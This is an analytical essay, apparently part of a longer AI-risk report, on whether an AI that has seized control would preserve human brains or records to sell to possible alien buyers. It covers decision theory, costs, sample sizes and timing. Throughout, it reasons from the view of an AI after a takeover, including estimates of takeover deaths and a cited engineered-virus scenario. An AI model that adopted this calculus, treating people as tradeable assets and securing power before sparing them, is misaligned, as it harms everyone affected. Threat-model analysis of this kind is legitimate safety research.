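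Hayden Wilkinson argues that recklessness is the least bad choice. Harris, in *Summary: In defence of fanaticism*, explains that anyone who rejects it must refuse good trades, and must also either choose inconsistently between small and large stakes or treat two almost identical probabilities completely differently. If they avoid recklessness by putting a ceiling on total value, their choices can also depend on things they can't affect. For example, how much good it does to save a life today would depend on how many good lives there were in ancient Egypt, because those lives bring the total closer to the ceiling.

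Beckstead and Thomas find both options troubling. They argue that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite one. An AI that followed such a theory might hardly care how many stars a buyer would pay. It would ask whether keeping human records made it slightly more or less likely to learn of some unlimited source of energy from aliens. Nobody could answer that, and the estimate in this report would be useless for predicting what the AI would do.

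The problem seems less severe for the records, for two reasons. First, a buyer can't pay more stars than it has, so a linear AI that trusts ordinary physics can put an upper limit on the price. Second, the middle case doesn't rely on a tiny probability. The AI has about a one in six chance of finding a buyer and a one in fifty chance of getting more than the average price, and many cautious people would make a small bet at those odds.

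Philosophical objections to timidity also don't make an AI reckless. According to Thornley and MacAskill, their bounded utility function satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice, so nobody can use the usual series of losing trades to exploit an agent that has it. They expect a sophisticated AI with these preferences would have little reason to abandon them, however odd they look to us.

### Ignoring small chances

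Another way to avoid recklessness is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. As Beckstead and Thomas explain, the simplest version fails because the answer depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. In the middle case, the probability that some alien buys the records is one sixth, but the probability of a sale at any exact price, such as 41,507,322 stars, is tiny. An AI that applied the threshold to exact prices would ignore every possible sale.

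A better version, which they call tail discounting, ignores the most extreme outcomes at each end, except to break ties. Suppose the AI ignores the best 1 percent of outcomes. Since a sale has a probability of one sixth, the AI ignores the best 6 percent of sales. If every order of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁶ is equally likely, those are the sales at prices above about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The table shows how different thresholds would affect a linear AI's decision.

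| Best outcomes ignored | Expected payoff | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | about a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | about a day |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁹ | 5 or 6 hours |
| 1 in 20 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 10 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | under a hundredth of a second |
| 1 in 6 or more | 0 | none |

An AI that ignored chances below one in a million or one in a billion might be protected from the devil, but it would have almost the same reason to keep the records. It would behave very differently only if it ignored chances of several percent, which would make it a poor planner in general.

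The table also applies only if the AI evaluates the sale separately from its other resources. If it applies the rule to its total resources, the best outcomes are the ones in which it has the universe to itself and never sells anything. In the outcomes where it can sell, it has far fewer resources, and even the highest price adds only a millionth to them. A sale at that price therefore doesn't count as an extreme outcome, and the AI would include nearly all of the expected payoff.

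### Attention

Keeping records for a billion years takes attention as well as materials, which is one reason an AI might never do so. But the attention required is too small to change the decision of an AI whose utility is linear in resources. The expected payoff in the middle case is worth about 600 million stars, and designing an archive would use far less than the output of one.

Attention is more valuable during the takeover, when the AI has to preserve people's brains and might still lose. If it is defeated, it loses its whole endowment, which averages about 10 billion galaxies when the probability of contact is one half. For a linear AI, the records are therefore not worth making if doing so raises the chance of defeat by more than about six in ten trillion. Rounding up billions of people could easily raise it by more than that, unless the AI waits until its position is secure.

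An AI with bounded utility has even more reason to put safety first. Suppose its endowment with neighbours would be 100 times b, so that it is almost completely satisfied either way. Selling the records would still raise its expected utility, as the marginal-utility argument implies, but only by about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁰ of the difference between having nothing and having everything. Any fixed loss of utility would outweigh that gain, even one from a faint preference for simpler plans. This doesn't apply to a fixed loss of resources, because the bound on utility also shrinks the effect of losing them.

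The AI would also have to keep caring about the archive. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* offered a toy model in which an AI usually, but not always, picks the option it values more. If saving the Earth takes one decision, a slight preference for it has some chance of winning. If the AI has to choose again at every step of a long plan, it has many chances to switch to something it likes better. An archive recopied once a century for a billion years has to survive ten million decisions. For the archive to have an even chance of lasting that long, the AI's chance of dropping it at each decision can't be more than about seven in 100 million. Reliable machinery might easily manage this if nobody ever reconsiders the project, but an AI that regularly reviews its low-value projects might not.

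### Is a billionth of everything a small amount?

The commenter who pointed out that a billionth of an AI's resources could be a galaxy thought Greenblatt had left out a step. In the commenter's view, an AI that cared slightly about humans would give up a galaxy for them only if it had strongly diminishing returns on everything else it wanted, or an unusual desire for variety.

Greenblatt denied assuming either. He distinguished two ways an agent might care about something. It might be willing to devote a certain share of its resources to it, however many resources it turns out to have. Or it might be willing to give up a certain amount of other value, in which case the share shrinks as its resources grow. He predicted that some AIs would care in the first way, and observed that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

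His critics doubted that this would apply to AIs. The commenter accepted that caring by share describes some human behaviour, and perhaps minds made of several competing parts, but thought it was a bad fit for a typical AI trained by reinforcement learning. Another argued that it would require a human-like insensitivity to scale, which would damage an advanced AI's abilities in other areas. A third allowed each living person eight tonnes of matter and estimated that the best possible computer of that mass could do as much in one second as all of today's computers in 3 billion years.

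Both sides agree that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't spare us, so they disagree only about how many AIs are like that. The human example shows that other kinds of minds are possible, but it is weak evidence about how common they would be among AIs.

An AI can decide whether to keep records for sale without settling whether a star is a tiny share of its wealth or an enormous thing in its own right, because the resources it would use and the payment it expects are both measured in stars. The third commenter estimates that even the matter in the five milligrams of DNA that hold one person's wiring list could instead do nearly two years of the world's computing every second. An AI that minds losing this should still store the list if it expects to gain more matter than it uses. In the same way, someone who eats only peaches should keep a few apples if a neighbour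 is likely enough to swap peaches for them.

An AI can therefore have one motive without the other. An AI that cares about people by share might preserve them even if it were sure it was alone in the universe. A linear AI that doesn't care about people might keep records of everyone, then delete them if it learned that no buyer was coming.

### Goals that aren't about resources

Some AIs might want things that take hardly any resources. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) argues that developers should consider satisfying such unintended preferences, because refusing makes the AI an adversary unnecessarily. For example, an AI might want only for a certain number in a computer's memory to stay high. Once it controls the computer, a million extra galaxies are of no direct use to it, so its marginal utility for resources might be zero. In that case,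 the inequality gives it no reason to keep records, however high the price.

But such an AI may still want resources to protect the computer. Thornley and MacAskill note that resources help with almost any goal, so an agent can want them without valuing them for their own sake. If each extra galaxy makes the computer slightly safer from neighbours, the AI's utility function over resources is concave or bounded after all. Neighbours also make protection more urgent, so a payment is worth more to the AI when a buyer appears.

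Other goals could prevent the sale. Greenblatt mentions AIs that don't want a fast industrial expansion, perhaps because they dislike change. An AI that stayed at home would meet a buyer only if the buyer came to it, and might have to offer the records in return for being left alone. He also mentions that training makes humans highly salient, so an AI might end up with preferences about humans in particular. It might want to keep us for itself, change us or get rid of us. Such an AI would place a positive or negative value on the records themselves, which we would have to add to the expected payment.

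### Which of these AIs would take over?

The scenario starts with an AI that has already seized power, which some kinds of AI are more likely to attempt. Thornley and MacAskill want developers to train AIs to have sharply diminishing marginal utility for resources, so that modest wages would keep them from rebelling. In their main example, an AI prefers a 51 percent chance of about $400 to a 50 percent chance of controlling the universe. An AI with these preferences would rebel only if it thought success was more likely than getting paid. Greenblatt expects impatient AIs to care less about taking over and to be more willing to make deals with humans.

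An AI that takes over is therefore more likely to be patient and have close to linear utility than an AI picked at random. Patience favours keeping the records, but linearity limits the acceptable delay to about a day, far less than the seven or eight years in the concave cases. This selection effect is weaker if the AI is powerful enough to be sure of winning, because then even a very cautious AI might rebel. Thornley and MacAskill warn that an AI trained to be cautious with small sums might not stay cautious when it could gain the universe.

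## How many people to record, and when to decide

So far the estimate has treated the archive as all or nothing, but the AI can record as many or as few people as it likes. It should keep adding records until the next one's expected payoff only just covers its cost. If V(n) is the price of an archive of n people and c is the cost of one more record, the AI stops when

P × S × (V(n + 1) − V(n)) = c

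The one-minute delay for preserving everyone's brains gives a rough value for c. In the middle case, a resource-linear AI loses about 400,000 stars on average by waiting that minute, mostly because it might have the universe to itself. Divided among 8.2 billion people, the loss is about one twenty-thousandth of a star per person.

### A sample or everyone

The scientific buyer in the earlier example would pay 5.5 × 10⁻¹² of the endowment, or 550,000 stars if the AI has a million galaxies. Suppose that the buyer would learn half as much from records of 100 people as from records of everyone, and that records of n people are worth n/(n + 100) of the full price.

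| People recorded | Share of the full price from a scientist | Share from a buyer who pays per person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 percent | 0.000001 percent |
| 1,000 | 91 percent | 0.00001 percent |
| 1 million | 99.99 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 8.2 billion | 100 percent | 100 percent |

With a one in six chance of a sale, records of everyone have an expected payoff of about 92,000 stars, far less than the 400,000 they cost. But the first thousand people account for 91 percent of that payoff and cost a twentieth of a star. The AI should stop at about 430,000 people, where the next record would add only what it costs, a twenty-thousandth of a star. If each record cost a hundred times as much, the best number would still be about 43,000.

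The AI should choose the sample carefully. A buyer might well want records of the people who built the AI most, but if there were 10,000 of them, a thousand people chosen at random worldwide would have only about a 1 in 800 chance of including one. A thousand strangers would also reveal little about friendship or politics, so the AI might do better to record whole villages.

For a buyer concerned for each person, the last record is worth as much as the first. At the average price from the middle case, everyone together would sell for about 3.6 billion stars. That is 0.44 stars per person, or 0.07 after allowing for the chance of a sale, which is about 1,500 times the cost of a record. The AI should therefore record everyone it can reach at that cost. If the same buyer would pay only 100,000 stars for everyone, the AI should record no one, because each record would cost more than it is expected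 to earn. Recording only some people is best only if some are harder to reach than others, or if the buyer has a fixed budget and would pay as much for a million people as for all of them.

If the AI expects only scientists to buy its records, the chance that it records any particular person is about one in 19,000. In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Greenblatt asked MIRI, Soares's institute, to defend the idea that AIs would keep only some people's scans, but he thought it fair to describe an AI that did so as "killing all of us". The calculation supports a partial archive if the buyers are scientists, but not if they are generous rescuers.

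### How much detail

The AI should likewise add detail to its records as long as the extra detail raises the expected payment by more than it costs to collect.

Texts are the easiest to collect, because much of what people have written is already in data centres. Even a transcript of everything a person says in 80 years, at 16,000 words a day, would take about 3 gigabytes. A genome of 3 billion letters takes about 0.75 gigabytes, so everyone's genomes would fit in about 30 grams of DNA at the storage density used earlier. The AI would need a tissue sample from each person, but it wouldn't have to preserve anyone's brain.

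A genome describes a body and some tendencies of the mind, but identical twins share a genome and are still different people. A person's writing contains more information about them as an individual, though today's AI systems recover little of it. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether language models could use a person's writing to answer a personality questionnaire as that person would. The predictions mostly stayed close to what the model would expect of people in general. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gave models each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the models with the people on 164 new outcomes. The average correlation was only 0.20.

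Interviews seem to work better. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models given interviews scored 0.83 on a standard social survey, where 1 means predicting people's answers as well as their own earlier answers do. Models given only demographic facts scored 0.74, so the interviews closed about a third of the gap to 1. A superhuman AI would presumably infer more from the same words, but it couldn't recover memories a person never mentioned.

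A scientist might be content with this. If texts and genomes supplied 90 percent of what the scientist wanted to know, brain scans would add only the last tenth of the price. That would still justify scanning, but the best number of people to scan would fall from 430,000 to about 136,000. Uncompressed brain images of a thousand people would take less space than wiring lists for everyone, so the AI could easily keep a small sample in full detail and only texts and genomes for the rest.

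A rescuer needs a record detailed enough to bring back a particular person. It might pay nothing for a less detailed record, and detail beyond what it needs adds little. Nobody knows how much detail is enough, which is a reason to preserve the brain itself and decide later how finely to scan it.

### The timing problem

The AI has to preserve people before they die, when it may still be weak. Turchin has pointed out that scanning brains takes a lot of resources for a very young AI, so it might have to keep people alive until a later stage, when it would have less use for their atoms. In proto.life's *5 ways to save humanity from a malicious ai* (2021), he predicts that the AI that tries to eliminate humanity will do so at about that early stage, when it is superintelligent but still "adolescent".

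We can put numbers on Turchin's point using the middle case with the average price, in which a linear AI would accept a delay of about a day to record everyone, or about a hundred-thousandth of a second per person. If the AI's industry is the size of humanity's today, its power supply of 12 trillion watts produces about 35 kilowatt-hours in that time, roughly the energy in four litres of petrol. That might be enough to collect a person and preserve the brain chemically, although machines to do the work could be scarcer than energy.

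Scanning a brain with present-day microscopes would take about 750 million times as much energy as the limit allows per person. A scan would fit within the limit only once the AI's industry used about a 40,000th of the sun's output. Scanning even a thousand people at the start would delay an industry of today's size by about three months. A young AI should therefore preserve brains and scan them later, unless it finds a far more efficient method.

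A small archive is much easier to collect early. About 170,000 people die every day from ordinary causes, so an AI able to reach them in time could gather 430,000 brains in three days without rounding anybody up. The sample would contain too many old and sick people, but the AI could partly correct this by choosing among the dead.

Turchin also suggested building a space station with an apartment for each person, an option between storing data and preserving the Earth. He estimated its volume at about a thousand cubic kilometres, a billionth of the Earth's. People would not need to be scanned, but a young AI would struggle to build the station in time. One respondent argued that freezing or chemically preserving people should take far fewer resources.

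### Keeping the choice open

When the AI has to act, it knows little about which aliens exist or what they want. It can delete a record at any time, but it can't record someone whose brain has decayed. Option value is the extra value of a plan that leaves a choice open until more is known, compared with the best plan that settles everything now.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that preserving people's brains costs 1 unit, and scanning and maintaining them costs another 20. The AI has a one in ten chance of later learning that buyers are likely, in which case the records are worth 100 units. Otherwise they are worth 5.

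| Plan | Result after good news | Result after bad news | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preserve and scan everyone now | 79 | −16 | −6.5 |
| Preserve now, scan only after good news | 79 | −1 | 7 |

If the AI had to decide at the start, it would record nobody. If it can preserve the brains and wait for news before deciding whether to scan them, the project is worth 7 units, all of it option value. The AI loses the 1 unit it puts into preservation nine times out of ten, but it should preserve the brains as long as the chance of good news is above 1 in 80. If the news is wrong one time in five, the option is still worth 2.7 units. It is worth nothing if no news will arrive before the brains decay or the AI has to scan them.

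Chakrabarti (2025) makes a similar argument in *epistle to the successor*, a letter to future AIs that updates an earlier one by other writers. An AI that intends to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now, so it should keep humanity and the biosphere in case it finds a use for them. Chakrabarti adds that destroying them and restoring them later might take more resources than keeping them, and that restored humans would trust the AI less. The argument from possible future uses is stronger for individuals than for ecosystems, because the AI can't restore a particular person without a record. But keeping the whole biosphere alive would delay the AI's expansion much more than preserving brains would.

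The invented example probably overstates how much the AI would give up in the second stage. Once the probes have left, the AI hardly needs the resources that scanning uses, so it would have little reason to discard preserved brains even after bad news. It might still destroy them if it discovered a neighbour likely to steal them and use them against the AI. The news may also come late, since fast-expanding neighbours are almost invisible until they arrive. In that case the AI would keep the records until it met a neighbour, then sell or delete them.

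### When there is no time

An AI racing against others would lose more from even a short delay than it could expect to gain from recording people. Suppose two equally matched AIs each double their industry every month, and their final shares depend on how much industry they have. If one pauses for a minute to preserve everyone, it ends up with about eight millionths less than it would have had. That loss is more than a thousand times the expected payoff in the middle case with the average price, even before correcting for the larger endowment the AI would have without neighbours. The AI could still copy texts it already held.

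The takeover might also kill people before the AI can preserve them. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that if the later industrial expansion doesn't wipe everyone out, the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction. He expects more deaths if the AI is weaker, because it would find it harder to secure power without killing people. One commenter thought an AI would release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to manage without us.

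This would ruin an archive meant for rescuers but might hardly affect one meant for scientists. If 99.99 percent of people died too quickly to preserve, 820,000 would be left, nearly twice the number in the best scientific archive. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* described such an outcome, in which almost 8 billion people die and the AI scans the rest. A MIRI staff member gave about even odds that the AI would store no human brain states long-term.

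### Many possible bidders

An AI that doesn't know who will bid might choose the form of record that suits the most buyers. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* favoured uploads for this reason. The commenter thought the AI would lose only the few buyers who insist that the original solar system continue without interruption, which the commenter called a weirdly specific thing to care about so strongly.

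Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans that humans regard as about as bad as death. He also pointed out that some buyers might pay the AI not to do such things. If so, scanning people against their will could put off the customer who would pay the most to please several who would pay less.

His reply is somewhat persuasive because the average price depends mostly on the most generous buyers. Suppose ten buyers would each pay 1 unit for scans, and an eleventh would pay 100, but only for living people the AI had never harmed. The AI would then earn 10 units from scans and 100 from living people, even though more buyers would accept scans. The commenter answered that generous buyers might want to help humans without giving humans exactly what they want. For example, they might provide a pleasant zoo that also served some other purpose.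 An AI might also scan people without asking, reasoning that they would approve after thinking about it for a month. Greenblatt agreed that it is hard to say whether that counts as killing them.

The AI could partly avoid the choice by preserving a few thousand brains for buyers who want untouched copies and keeping everyone else alive. It could still turn the living people into records later, whereas anyone restored from a record would already have been killed once. The drawback is that sheltering people may delay the AI longer than preserving brains would. If sheltering takes a month and preserving brains takes almost no time, a linear AI would need an average price about 30 times as high to justify the shelters. If the two delays are similar, as Greenblatt expects, even a modest premium for living people would be enough.
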